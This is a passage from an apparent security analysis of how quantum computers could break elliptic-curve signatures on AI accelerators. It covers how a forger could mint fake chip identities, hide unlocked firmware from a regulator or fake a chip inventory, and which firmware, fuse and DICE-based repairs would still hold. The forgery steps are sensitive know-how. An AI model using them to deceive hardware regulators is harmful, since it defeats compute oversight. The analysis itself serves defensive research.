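At one key a month, a forger needs 83 years to compute a thousand device keys, which give him a thousand identities. He needs only a month to compute a Provisioner CA key, and can then generate key pairs on a laptop and certify as many chips as he likes.

Invented chips are also harder to catch than stolen identities. A stolen identity belongs to a real chip, which may go on attesting. If that chip attests to a bank in Frankfurt on the same afternoon that its double attests to a regulator in Singapore, only someone who compares the two records will know that something is wrong. An invented chip has no original whose records could conflict with its own.

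Nvidia's revocation service is a poor safeguard against invented chips, because a request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number and doesn't include the chip's public key. The service can check whether Nvidia has withdrawn a serial number, but not whether the key the verifier received is the one Nvidia certified under that number. Checking the key would require a register of every public key Nvidia has issued.

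Cleaning up after a CA break is also far more disruptive. If Nvidia revokes a thousand device certificates, it loses a thousand chips, but if it revokes a CA, every genuine chip under that CA fails verification too, until it gets a certificate from a new one. The loss depends on how many chips one key covers. For its switch trays, the units that hold the network switches in a rack, Nvidia (2026) describes one common root, an intermediate CA, and below it several provisioning CAs for each manufacturing facility. This split limits the damage from a broken provisioning key but not from a broken root key.

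The vendor can replace a CA key but not a device key, which gives attackers a reason to target device keys. An attacker who computes a chip's private key can impersonate that chip for as long as anyone accepts the key as proof of identity.

### The public keys are already out

Owners of cryptocurrency are sometimes told to keep their public keys hidden behind a hash until they need them. AI chips can't do this, because a certificate exists to show a public key to strangers. The identity keys are safe today because, as Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* puts it for one of the company's rack systems, only the attesting parts themselves know the private halves. The public halves are all over the place:

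- BlueField-3 network cards send their complete certificate chain to anyone who makes the standard request for it, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.
- The root, intermediate and provisioning CA certificates for what appear to be the Vera Rubin switch trays are available for download from Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*.
- The documentation for the revocation service prints the responder's public key in full, all 97 bytes of it.
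- A wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, reproduces the certificate of the key that signs reference values for the ConnectX-7 network adapter. The key is on P-384, and the certificate is valid until the end of 2039.

Each customer who has verified an H100 has received that chip's device certificate, as has any service that did the checking, and nobody can recall those copies.

Withholding the certificates wouldn't have worked anyway, since an ECDSA signature gives away the public key. Write R for the point kG, whose x-coordinate is r. Multiplying the signing equation s = (e + rd)/k by k and then by G gives sR = eG + rQ, so

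Q = (sR − eG) / r

Everything on the right is public except which of the two points with x-coordinate r the signer used, and anyone can try both. Anyone with one attestation certificate can therefore work out the device identity public key, even without having seen the chip's own certificate.

Expiry dates offer little protection. In Intel's sample token, the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027, but the GPU's own certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate that never expires. This is sensible for a key that nobody can replace, but it means that no verifier will reject these keys just because they are old.

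### A server that claims firmware it does not run

Suppose a regulator requires operators of Terns to run firmware release 12, which limits how many chips can work on one job. An operator with eight Terns in a server has the vendor's firmware-signing key and wants to run the same release without the limit.

Gu and colleagues assume that whoever runs the host can flash a GPU's firmware, detach the GPU or hand it to another virtual machine, so only the vendor's signature prevents the operator from running altered firmware. Once the operator can forge that signature, the boot ROM accepts the altered release and the chip starts without the limit.

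However, the boot ROM has also put the altered firmware's hash in the attestation certificate, and that firmware can't sign a different one. When the regulator asks for a report, it finds a hash that isn't on the list. Intel's document shows a similar failure on Nvidia hardware, although a version mismatch caused it. One of two GPUs has a valid signature, a matching nonce, certificates in good standing and secure boot switched on, but its firmware comparison fails and the overall result is "false".

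Breaking the firmware signature has let the operator run any firmware he likes, but he can't yet hide this from the regulator. To do that, he also needs the device identity keys of his eight chips, or the CA key that certifies them. He can then sign attestation certificates that contain the hash of the genuine release 12, and they will pass all the regulator's checks. A forged reference list would also work if he could get the regulator to download it.

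This division holds only if code that nobody can change measures the first piece of firmware. The Tern was designed that way, but it is less clear whether the H100 was. Gu and colleagues link the Device Identity Certificate to a boot ROM in the GPU System Processor, which suggests that fixed code does the measuring, but they also report that only the Secure Processor can access the fused key. If the measuring code is in mutable firmware, an attacker who forged that firmware could make it report any hash, and would need only the firmware-signing key to run the forged firmware and conceal it.

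### A data centre that reports chips it does not own

Suppose an operator has told the regulator it holds 10,000 Terns but has secretly sold 4,000 of them to a prohibited buyer. Every month the regulator sends each chip a nonce to sign. The 6,000 remaining Terns can sign theirs. To answer for the other 4,000, the operator could compute each chip's private device key. It could instead compute only the CA's private key, sign new certificates for 4,000 fake chips in a few seconds, and have a server respond for them.

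If this were Nvidia hardware and the regulator used Intel's service, which accepts up to eight GPUs per request, the inventory would take 1,250 requests, and all of them would pass. The combined attestation that Intel recommends also covers the server's main processor, so the operator would need forged processors too. This would take more work but add no new kind of obstacle, because those processors' attestation keys also rely on elliptic curves.

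If the regulator had recorded each chip's public key on delivery, it could detect the stand-ins because their keys would not match, and the operator would again have to compute 4,000 keys. Even a simple list of chip identifiers would catch careless forgeries. Intel's document includes nearly a dozen sample policies for judging GPU reports. They check details such as the overall result, the hardware model and the driver version, but none compares a chip's identifier with a list of known chips. In ordinary use this comparison is unnecessary because a valid signature already shows that the chip is genuine.

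Stand-ins also can't do any computing beyond signing, such as training a model, and an inspector who walked down the aisles would count 6,000 chips. The forgery therefore only delays discovery until someone inspects the site. An operator who wanted to *hide* chips wouldn't need forgery, because attestation can prove that a chip is present but not that there are no others.

### Which forgery does more damage

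The US National Security Agency appears to side with those who fear forged firmware most. D'Onghia and Lioy report that the agency's CNSA 2.0 suite, the set of algorithms it approves for national-security systems, explicitly prioritizes post-quantum firmware signing. They argue that firmware is the first layer of trusted software, stays in use for a long time and is hard to update, so a compromise can undermine everything above it. One could add that a single firmware-signing key may cover a whole generation of chips. Forged firmware can also copy a customer's data out of the chip or remove a limit, and it harms even owners who have never requested an attestation report.

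Valsorda is more worried about attestation. He writes that none of the keys and roots behind hardware attestation are post-quantum and that he has heard of no progress in replacing them, so attestation "can't be relied upon". He had to reassess a whole project because of this. He doesn't compare forged firmware with forged identities, and his judgement covers hardware attestation in general, not Nvidia's chips specifically. But firmware signing does nothing to prevent the attestation failure he describes.

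I think most of the disagreement goes away once it's clear who the attacker is. A government agency that owns its servers is worried about an outsider installing a malicious firmware update. It can see its own chips, so a forged identity hardly threatens it. A regulator, or a bank that rents capacity, is worried about the operator, who already controls the hardware. Because the regulator and the bank see only the attestation report, a forged identity is a serious threat to them. It could also give the attacker access to the bank's data, because the bank's virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with whatever passes for the GPU.

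For a regulator checking chips remotely, forged identities are worse than forged firmware. If only the firmware signature is broken, attestation still reveals altered firmware, at least where fixed code does the measuring. But if the identity keys are broken, the regulator can't learn from secure boot that 4,000 chips are gone, even if the firmware signature holds. Forged firmware would be worse for a rule that the chip's firmware enforces without reporting to anyone, such as a built-in limit that no outsider checks, because the firmware signature is then the only defence.

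### What still holds afterwards

Hash functions remain secure after the signatures are broken. A verifier that saved the correct firmware hashes beforehand can still recognise the genuine release, and the chip still measures its firmware accurately. But the signature on the chip's report can now be forged, so the verifier can't tell whether the reported hash came from the chip. The saved hashes are more useful to an inspector who can read the firmware from the board and hash it herself.

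Long symmetric secrets also remain secure, and Valsorda argues that even 128-bit keys need no replacement. He writes that if a quantum computer is limited to about as many sequential operations as today's machines can run in a decade, searching for such a key would take a circuit of about 2¹⁰⁶ operations. The exception is a symmetric key that two parties agreed on through a public-key exchange, as the H100 and its driver do for their working keys. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and GPU could later break the exchange and decrypt all of it. The investment firm a16z crypto thinks quantum timelines are often overstated, but its *Quantum computing and blockchains* says attackers are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

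D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can collect signatures and attack them retroactively. An attacker can't change whether a report signed by a chip in 2026 was true, but can forge a backdated one. After the *break date*, the first day an attacker can compute private keys from public ones, anyone with the chip's private key can write a report, date it 2026 and sign it. The forged signature is as valid as the original, so an auditor who finds both reports in an archive can't tell which is genuine.

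The verifier can still tell a genuine report from a later forgery if it has evidence that the report existed before the break date. To create that evidence, it can hash the report and put the hash where nobody can alter it afterwards, such as in a newspaper or a public log with many independent copies. A time-stamp that depends only on an elliptic-curve signature isn't enough, because it can be forged too. The method takes few resources even for a large fleet. If 100,000 chips report every day, the verifier hashes the reports in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*, and *Q-Day survival guide*, a talk by a security engineer at Red Hat (Savage, 2026), lists it among the constructions that remain secure. The verifier publishes only the final value, which is 48 bytes with SHA-384. To prove later that a particular report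 was among the 100,000, it needs to show only 17 other hashes.

A report with such a time-stamp keeps its full value as evidence about the past. It doesn't show that the chip is still there, or that signatures made with its key today come from the chip. Likewise, a device certificate that was in a public log in 2026 remains good evidence that Nvidia certified that key, even after somebody breaks Nvidia's CA.

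It is hard to know which reports are old enough to trust. Savage says of digital forgery that "we won't know when this begins", and an intelligence service with the first machine able to break the signatures would have good reason to keep it secret. A time-stamp from 2026 is probably safe, but one from the year before the first public demonstration may not be, so the verifier has to decide how much of the record from before the demonstration to discard.

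## What firmware updates can and cannot change

Suppose the Tern's vendor wants to protect the chips it has already sold, and starts some years before anyone can break elliptic-curve cryptography. The vendor can't change the boot ROM, which accepts only elliptic-curve signatures. But it can change everything the ROM loads, so it can deliver a lot of new cryptography in an ordinary update.

### Adding post-quantum checks above the ROM

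The update could go like this:

1. The vendor splits the firmware into a small loader and the main firmware. It signs the loader with its old elliptic-curve key, since the ROM accepts nothing else.
2. The vendor puts a post-quantum public key into the loader, along with code for checking signatures against it. The ROM starts the loader, and the loader runs the main firmware only if its post-quantum signature is valid.
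3. The main firmware checks whatever it loads in the same way, including future updates before it stores them.
4. For the encrypted link with the driver, the main firmware replaces Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key.
5. The loader generates a post-quantum attestation key at each start. Reports get a new format with two signatures, an elliptic-curve one for old verifiers and a post-quantum one for new verifiers.

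Step 5 is not sufficient, because the new attestation key must be authenticated. If the old device identity key signs it, a forger who has computed the old identity key can sign an attestation key of his own, so the chip also needs a new long-term key.

On an H100, the new checks would most naturally go in the FSP's firmware. Nvidia would also have to change the driver, because the driver file *fsp.rs* (Hubbard, 2026) returns an error if the public key or signature for GSP-FMC is longer than 384 bytes. Every post-quantum signature that NIST has approved is longer than that.

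Nvidia could define a new version of the start-up message, as it did between Hopper and Blackwell, or keep the current message and put the post-quantum signature inside the firmware image. The driver reads the hash, the public key, the signature and the image from separate sections of the firmware file, and limits the length of all of these except the image. A post-quantum signature would therefore have to be in the image to reach the FSP without a change to the driver.

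### Whether the larger signatures fit

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 384-bit curve | 97 | 96 |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 |
| LMS, 192-bit hash, up to 1,024 signatures | at most 64 | 1,504 |
| LMS, 256-bit hash, up to 32,768 signatures | at most 64 | 2,672 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The LMS signature sizes are from *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026), and the ML-DSA-65 sizes are from *Zirah* (2026), a paper about a signing device. The other post-quantum figures are from D'Onghia and Lioy, whose range for LMS signatures starts at 2,500 bytes and so leaves out the shorter variant.

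An LMS key pair can sign only a fixed number of times, because each signature uses up a one-time key and reusing one makes forgery possible. D'Onghia and Lioy point out that in secure boot the signer keeps count of the signatures, so the limit adds no complexity to the chip. A vendor that signs one release a week would take almost twenty years to use up 1,024 signatures. D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based schemes such as LMS for secure boot because these depend only on well-studied hash functions, whereas lattice-based schemes depend on problems that researchers have studied for less time.

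Checking an LMS signature is nearly all hashing. In the 256-bit variant, the signer splits the firmware's hash into 64 groups of four bits and adds three more groups as a checksum. For each of the 67 groups, the signer hashes a secret value repeatedly, the number of times given by the group's value (0 to 15). The verifier extends each of these chains of hashes to a length of 15, hashes the end points together, and follows a Merkle tree up to the public key. Completing the chains takes about 500 hashes on average, and the whole check takes about as much work as hashing 36 KB of data. Nvidia puts the firmware package for the external root of trust in its GB200 switch trays at 225 KB, so hashing that package takes about six times as long as checking an LMS signature on it.

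Checking an RSA-3072 signature also takes little computation. With the usual public exponent, 65,537, it takes 17 multiplications of 3,072-bit numbers. Checking a signature on a 384-bit elliptic curve takes several hundred point additions and doublings. *Zirah* identifies the number-theoretic transform, a fast method for multiplying polynomials, as the step that dominates ML-DSA's running time on microcontrollers. As a rough estimate, optimised code needs three million clock cycles to check an ML-DSA-65 signature on a Cortex-M4, a small processor core common in security chips, which is about 30 milliseconds at 96 MHz. LMS in software would take perhaps 10 milliseconds.

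*Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* measured both schemes in gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Its LMS check used about 270,000 gas on average over 40 signatures, while an optimised ML-DSA-44 check used about 1.2 million. Ethereum's prices for hashing and arithmetic don't match the time these operations take on a microcontroller, so the roughly fourfold difference doesn't carry over to boot times. The result does agree with an evaluation D'Onghia and Lioy cite, which found hash-based schemes the fastest to verify.

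The CEC1736, the H100's external root of trust, gives an idea of the memory limits. Microchip (2022) lists a 96 MHz Cortex-M4F, 384 KB of working memory, 2 or 4 MB of flash (rewritable storage) and 8 kilobits of one-time-programmable memory for the chip family. The largest temporary object in an ML-DSA-87 check is a table of 56 polynomials, which takes about 57 KB and fits easily in working memory. The one-time-programmable memory holds 1,024 bytes in total, less than the smallest ML-DSA public key, so the key would have to be stored in flash, with only its 48-byte hash in one-time-programmable memory. An LMS public key would fit there whole.

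Comparable figures for the H100's FSP are harder to find. But the FSP already handles firmware images far larger than any signature in the table, so a few extra kilobytes are unlikely to be the obstacle.

According to *Zirah*, the ML-DSA standard has one mode that signs the message itself, with an optional context string, and another that signs a hash of the message, and the verifier must make the same choices as the signer. The vendor can correct a bad choice in a loader with the next release, but a bad choice in ROM would be permanent.

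### A forged loader gets past all of it

After the break date, someone who wants to run his own firmware on an upgraded Tern proceeds as follows:

1. He takes the vendor's elliptic-curve public key from any firmware image and computes the private key.
2. He writes a loader that leaves out the post-quantum check.
3. He signs it with the vendor's key and gives it a version number high enough for the fuse counter.
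4. He puts it in place of the genuine loader and restarts the chip.

The ROM finds a valid signature and starts the loader. The loader never reads the vendor's post-quantum key, because the attacker has removed the code that used it. The attack works even if ML-DSA is secure. This is why D'Onghia and Lioy want post-quantum checks at the earliest possible level of the boot sequence. In the Tern, that level is the ROM, which nobody can change.

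A software setting that requires post-quantum signatures wouldn't help either. Nvidia's FSP has software settings, called "knobs", that switch features such as confidential computing on or off without a firmware update. According to the Linux kernel documentation, their persistent values are stored in a memory called the InfoROM. But firmware reads these settings, so an attacker who has replaced the firmware can ignore them. Only something the boot ROM itself reads could enforce the requirement.

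### Whom the upgrade still stops

The attacker in step 4 needs a way to put his loader on the chip. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* describes two ways to install firmware on its DGX H100 and H200 servers. One goes through the server's management controller and requires its address, a user name and a password. The other is a command run on the host's operating system. An attacker without access to either could still tamper with a download and hope that the owner installs it. Old firmware would accept the forged package, but upgraded firmware would check the post-quantum signature and reject it.

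That helps a company that runs its own servers and worries about outsiders. It helps much less with the parts of the H100's firmware that load with the driver at each start, since anyone who administers the host supplies those files anyway. It does not help a regulator who suspects the operator.

The upgrade also helps when one old algorithm is broken while another is still secure. A 384-bit elliptic curve will probably be broken before RSA-3072. If a chip's ROM checks RSA signatures and its later stages check elliptic-curve ones, post-quantum checks in the later stages protect the chip until RSA is broken too.

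The most lasting benefit is secrecy. Suppose a Tern switches to ML-KEM in 2027 and an attacker records its encrypted traffic. If he can forge the vendor's signature in 2035, he can replace the chip's firmware from then on, but the recording stays unreadable because he can't change what the chip ran in 2027. A vendor who can do only one of the five steps soon should probably start with the key exchange, because every month of delay adds recordings that someone may later decrypt.

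### Ways round the ROM

Several methods can make an old ROM enforce something stronger than its signature check, but all of them depend on features that the designers included before manufacture or on another chip.

| Method | What must already exist | Effect on an attacker who can forge the ROM's signature | Known on AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version counter in fuses | A counter that start-up code checks | None, he chooses the version number | Nvidia blocks one Hopper downgrade, by an unstated mechanism |
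| Hash of a new key in fuses | Spare fuses and a way to revoke the old key | Delay, unless the ROM also has a post-quantum algorithm | Not on the GPUs themselves |
| Hash of the last permitted firmware in fuses | A ROM mode that compares the image with that hash | Stops him | No known case |
| ROM patch | Patch slots and free fuses | Stops him if the patch adds a sound check | No known case |
| External root of trust with a post-quantum check | A board that lets it control the reset line and the flash | Stops him unless he alters the board | External chip yes, post-quantum check no |

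**Version counters.** Nvidia's chips have fuse counters like the Tern's, and the title of Nvidia's *Ratcheting* comes from the company's name for them. Nvidia's best documentation of the mechanism is for its Jetson modules, small computers for robots and similar devices. According to Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, the chip rejects software whose version number is lower than the one recorded in its fuses. After an update, it burns fuses until the two numbers match.

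Each step of the counter uses up one fuse. Binary counting would need far fewer fuses, but going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means turning a 1 back into a 0, which a fuse can't do. The Jetson has four groups of 32 fuses for this, enough for 128 updates, and the counter is off until the customer burns another fuse to enable it. There aren't enough fuses to give every later component its own counter, so a signed file lists their minimum versions, and only that file has a counter in the fuses.

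Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that a data-centre GPU system using Nvidia's confidential-computing features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier (HGX is Nvidia's multi-GPU board). The matrix doesn't say whether fuses enforce this. On another page, Nvidia says it burns some version fuses on its own production line and that software can't program them. On chips with only that kind of fuse, a later firmware release could not block older versions.

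A counter keeps an attacker from bringing back a genuine release that lacks the post-quantum check. This helps only until the attacker can forge the signature that the ROM checks, because he can then give his own firmware any version number. Forged firmware with access to the fuses could also burn all 128 at once, which would lock out every release the vendor had published until then.

Some chips can store more than one vendor key. Microchip's *CEC173x TFLX Product Brief* (2024), which covers a version of the CEC1736 with Microchip's own firmware, states that both the boot ROM and the firmware support several public keys and can revoke one whose private key has leaked. But a quantum computer that has broken one P-384 key can break the next in the same time. A new key helps permanently only if it uses a post-quantum algorithm that the ROM already contains.

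A spare key is a small exception if the fuses hold only its hash and the vendor has never published the public key. An attacker cannot then compute the private key, because Shor's algorithm needs the public key. The first release signed with the spare key reveals its public key and ends this protection. If breaking each key takes a month, each spare key gives the vendor about a month in which only it can sign firmware.

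The vendor could also give up signatures at the lowest level and instead burn the hash of one firmware image into the fuses. After that, the ROM starts only that image. Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to hashes, and a SHA-384 hash takes only 384 fuses.

The drawback is that nobody can fix a bug in the locked image. The vendor can reduce this problem by locking only the small loader from the first step of the upgrade. The loader then works like an additional boot ROM, and the vendor can still replace everything that runs after it, using post-quantum signatures. The loader would need very careful testing, but it could be short.

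Locking each chip to a fused hash of its firmware is the cleanest repair, but its conditions are hard to meet. The ROM must already have a mode that checks the image against the fused hash and ignores signatures, and the fuses must be writable after sale. Each chip must also run the release that writes the hash before the signature scheme is broken, because after that the vendor can't be sure that its own firmware is writing the fuses. An operator who expects to benefit from forged firmware later has an incentive to skip that release.

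**Patching the ROM.** Some chip designers include patch slots so they can fix bugs found after manufacture. At start-up, the ROM reads small corrections from fuses through these slots. A full ML-DSA check would be too large for most fuse arrays; the CEC1736's entire array is 1,024 bytes. But if the ROM already has a hashing routine, a patch that hashes the loader and compares the result with a fused value could take only a few dozen instructions. A patch slot might therefore add the missing hash lock, provided the chip also has free fuses that remain writable in the field. None of this is documented for the H100 or its successors.

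**An external root of trust** is the only method with hardware already on Nvidia's boards. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes a failed update on a server with H100s. The installer's file name identifies the root-of-trust chip as a CEC1736 and shows that owners can update its firmware. The update failed because the server's own secure boot was on, and Dell's solution is to turn it off.

According to Microchip's brief, the CEC1736 holds the main chip in reset at power-on and cuts it off from its flash. The boot ROM in the CEC1736 checks that chip's firmware, Soteria-G3. Soteria-G3 then checks the main chip's images, releases the reset line, and checks the images again as the main chip reads them. It also monitors the flash connection and can block forbidden writes. Nvidia's firmware for the CEC1736 may work differently.

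Judging by the memory sizes, Nvidia could add an ML-DSA or LMS check to the CEC1736's firmware. The check would have to run in software, because the hardware ciphers and signatures that Microchip lists for the chip (AES, RSA and elliptic curves) include no post-quantum signatures. But the chip's boot ROM verifies its firmware with P-384, so an attacker who broke that key could forge the CEC1736's firmware and then the FSP's. The update would therefore only require the attacker to break one more key.

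An external chip whose own ROM checks post-quantum signatures would close that hole, but it would check only what the GPU loads from flash. On an H100, that leaves out the images that come with the driver, so the FSP's firmware would have to check post-quantum signatures on those. Because the GPU's own ROM is unchanged, an operator who removes the external chip, or wires the flash and reset line around it, can still start the GPU with forged firmware. The external chip is optional in the start-up order that Gu and colleagues give, so the GPU can presumably start without one. A regulator would need tamper-evident seals or inspections to rely on the external chip.

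### Products with post-quantum secure boot

Several companies now sell parts of this solution. What matters most in each is which code checks the post-quantum code itself.

Microchip (2026) announced successors to the CEC1736 in April 2026. The TS1800 is a full external root of trust with hardware for ML-DSA, ML-KEM and LMS verification. It runs at up to 192 MHz, and Microchip claims up to twice the processing performance of its earlier controllers. The simpler TS50x checks post-quantum and P-384 signatures on firmware in flash and holds the main chipset in reset until the check succeeds. Microchip presents the TS50x as a way to retrofit elliptic-curve systems. It says secure boot is post-quantum from first power-on, unlike software approaches whose first measurements depend on classical cryptography.

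Microchip's criticism of software approaches is correct, though the company sells hardware. It calls the chips "drop-in" controllers, but that doesn't establish that they fit in the CEC1736's place on an Nvidia board. The CEC1736 is soldered on through 64 or 84 contacts, so replacing it would mean reworking every board. In April both products were available only to early adopters. Using them looks practical in the next board design, but retrofitting boards already in racks looks doubtful.

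Lattice Semiconductor, which makes small field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), targets the same position on the board. Help Net Security's *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers* reports that the company's package checks firmware with ML-DSA, LMS or XMSS (another hash-based scheme), resists rollback, and automatically restores damaged firmware. Lattice calls it production-ready and offers demonstration boards. These are Lattice's own claims, and they don't establish how its chip checks its own configuration at power-on. If that check uses an elliptic curve, the product has the same weakness as the CEC1736.

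wolfBoot, a boot program from the software company wolfSSL, is an example of the loader approach. Ishikiriyama (2026), in *Post-Quantum Signed and Encrypted Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot*, describes it on a board with AMD's Versal, a chip that combines processors with reconfigurable circuits. wolfBoot verifies every image with ML-DSA-87 and can fetch updates over a connection with a post-quantum key exchange. wolfSSL calls this configuration compliant with CNSA 2.0.

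However, wolfBoot runs after AMD's platform loader and Arm's Trusted Firmware, so anyone who can forge whatever signature protects the platform loader can also replace wolfBoot. In the announcement, "rollback" means that wolfBoot returns to the previous image if a new one fails to confirm that it works, whereas fuse counters prevent a return to older versions. This fallback improves reliability, but a vendor who also burns version counters must wait for the confirmation, or the chip will reject the previous image.

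Altera has gone furthest, with post-quantum checks in the built-in start-up of some of its FPGAs. Altera (2026) announced on 8 September that Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 devices with post-quantum secure boot were shipping. The release doesn't name the algorithm, but *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies it as ML-DSA and calls Agilex the first general-purpose FPGA family with post-quantum cryptography at the hardware root of trust. Electronic Design's *Post-Quantum Crypto Secures FPGA Boot* (2025) had already described the feature in one Agilex 5 series.

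FPGAs also start up from fixed code, although NIST's white paper treats them as an exception to the rule that a new algorithm needs a new chip. A table in Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* lists "updateable security" for all four Agilex families (3, 5, 7 and 9). Each has a security processor that boots from ROM and then runs firmware Altera can replace, and each can run post-quantum algorithms on the data it handles. Native post-quantum boot is available only on selected Agilex 3 and 5 variants. The owner of an Agilex 7 can add post-quantum algorithms by update, but has to buy a different chip to get a post-quantum check in the first step of start-up.

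## Giving deployed chips post-quantum keys before the old ones break

A firmware update can give the Tern an ML-DSA attestation key, but a verifier also needs evidence that the new key belongs to the Tern. The chip's elliptic-curve device identity key can provide that evidence as long as nobody can forge its signatures. In *early enrolment*, the chip generates a post-quantum key pair while the elliptic-curve key is still secure, and signs the new public key with the old private key. The vendor checks the signature, records the date and issues a post-quantum certificate. The signature has to be unforgeable only on the day the vendor checks it. If somebody computes the old private key ten years later, verifiers will no longer rely on it.

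The new private key has to come from a secret in the chip that a quantum computer can't reveal. The Tern has no such secret, because its fuses hold only a hash, a counter and the private key d. After the break date, anyone with a capable quantum computer can compute d from the public key Q.

### Deriving a key from a fused secret

Suppose the vendor had also burned a random 256-bit number U into each Tern, unrelated to d and with no public half. The DICE standard describes how to turn such a number into keys that depend on the firmware. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, and the core of it is in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). At each start, before any replaceable code runs, the boot ROM computes

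m = H(L)

c = HMAC(U, m)

L is the first code to run after the ROM's calculation. On the Tern, this is the loader. H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The standard calls U the Unique Device Secret and c the Compound Device Identifier. It also allows c = H(U ‖ m), the hash of U and m joined end to end, but rates HMAC as stronger because a plain hash's security in bits is only about half its output length. Nobody can work back from c to U with either formula.

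The ROM then blocks access to U and passes c to the loader. The standard leaves open what the loader does with it. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in details of that kind, including how to derive and certify key pairs. For ML-DSA the natural continuation is

z = KDF(c, "ML-DSA identity")

(P, S) = KeyGen(z)

KDF is a key derivation function, another one-way hash, and the text label makes it produce different keys for different purposes. The result z is a 32-byte seed from which ML-DSA always generates the same public key P and private key S, so the Tern can recompute S at each start instead of storing it. The IETF draft *Adapting Constrained Devices for PQC* (2026) describes modules that store only the seed and expand it on demand, and rates ML-DSA key generation as efficient compared with other post-quantum schemes.

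LMS works well for checking firmware but would be a bad choice here. Unless the chip kept its count of used one-time keys in protected storage, regenerating the same key pair at every start would also reset that count to zero, and the chip would soon reuse a one-time key.

### What a forged loader gets

After the break date, an operator can compute the vendor's signing key and use it to sign an altered loader L′. The ROM accepts the signature, but it also hashes the loader, gets m′ instead of m, and passes the loader c′ = HMAC(U, m′). From c′, the altered loader can only derive a key pair that the vendor never certified. To obtain S, the operator would need U or a second loader with the same SHA-384 hash as the genuine one.

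Early enrolment can therefore preserve attestation on a chip whose secure boot can't be repaired. The ROM still starts forged firmware, but that firmware can't sign with the enrolled key. If the regulator requires signatures by S, an operator who has removed a limit from his eight Terns can no longer hide this by computing their device identity keys.

The operator can still run the genuine release when the regulator checks and restart with the altered one an hour later. A reply is evidence only about the session in which the chip gave it. That is enough for a bank, because it can tie its encryption keys to that session and send no data outside it. A regulator who sends one challenge a month learns little about the rest of the month and would therefore need frequent, unannounced checks.

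The protection depends on several conditions about U and c:

- Only code that nobody can forge may read U. The Trusted Computing Group also permits a version in which the manufacturer can update the code that reads the secret. Such an update leaves c unchanged, because that code doesn't measure itself. If an elliptic-curve signature protects the updates, a forger can install code that simply hands him U.
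- The chip must block access to U before the loader starts and keep it blocked until the next reset. The standard suggests read-once memory, an explicit lock instruction, a separate security processor, or hardware that checks whether the processor is executing the authorised code.
- When someone switches on the debug port, reading U must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.
- U must be long enough, because its length caps the strength of every key derived from it. The Tern's 256 bits are enough.
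- No copy of U may leak from the factory. The standard notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know U, depending on how it got into the chip.
- The loader must keep c to itself. If a bug in the genuine loader leaks c, the attacker can compute S on a laptop and impersonate the chip.

The operator also has the chip in his own rack, where he can measure its power consumption. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, cite a 2025 attack on key generation in Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM. The attack needs only one recording of the chip's power use. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that ML-DSA is also vulnerable to this type of attack. If a chip derives S at every start, the operator can make a new recording each time he restarts it. An older chip would also have to do the calculation in software, without circuits built to hide it. These attacks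 take skill and physical access to each chip, so they are closer to today's risk of key extraction than to a break that works over the network.

### When the only fused secret is d

Now take U away again. A designer could put d in its place and compute c = HMAC(d, m). The resulting ML-DSA key would look as good as any other, but an attacker could get it as follows:

1. He takes Q from the chip's certificate.
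2. He computes d from Q with Shor's algorithm.
3. He downloads the loader and hashes it, which gives him m.
4. He computes c, then z, then S, exactly as the chip does.

On the toy curve with modulus 17, the chip publishes (0, 6). The attacker recovers the private key, 7, and calculates HMAC(7, m), so he never has to attack ML-DSA. With that one elliptic-curve key, he can also derive the chip's key for every other firmware release in a fraction of a second.

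Generating S at random doesn't avoid the problem. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, describes chips that generate a key once and store it encrypted, because FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires an approved random number generator. The encryption key depends on c, so different firmware can't decrypt the stored key. But on a chip that has only d, the encryption key also depends on d, so anyone who computes d and copies the board's memory can decrypt S. The method offers some protection against outsiders who know only Q, because they lack the memory contents, but an operator has the board and can copy its memory.

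The new key's security depends on the order of derivation. Intel's and AMD's processors calculate their elliptic-curve keys from a random secret, so an ML-DSA key derived from the same secret with a different label would stay safe even if the elliptic-curve keys were broken. This works only if the elliptic-curve key is derived through a one-way function. If a chip used c itself as its elliptic-curve private key, breaking that key would reveal c and everything derived from it.

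A vendor might also leave the chip alone and have a post-quantum CA issue a new certificate for its old public key, Q. Nobody could forge the new certificate, and it would correctly state that Q belongs to chip number 4711. But an attacker with a quantum computer could still compute the private key d from Q and answer as chip 4711.

The one benefit of re-signing is that nobody can invent chips under a post-quantum CA. The operator who sold 4,000 Terns would have to compute 4,000 device keys instead of one CA key. That would take him more than 300 years at one key a month, but twelve weeks at half an hour per key. For chips with no other secret, re-signing looks like a cheap stopgap until quantum computers become fast.

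### What Nvidia has published about its fuses

Whether an H100 could enrol safely depends on whether its fuses hold a per-chip secret other than d. The public evidence doesn't settle this.

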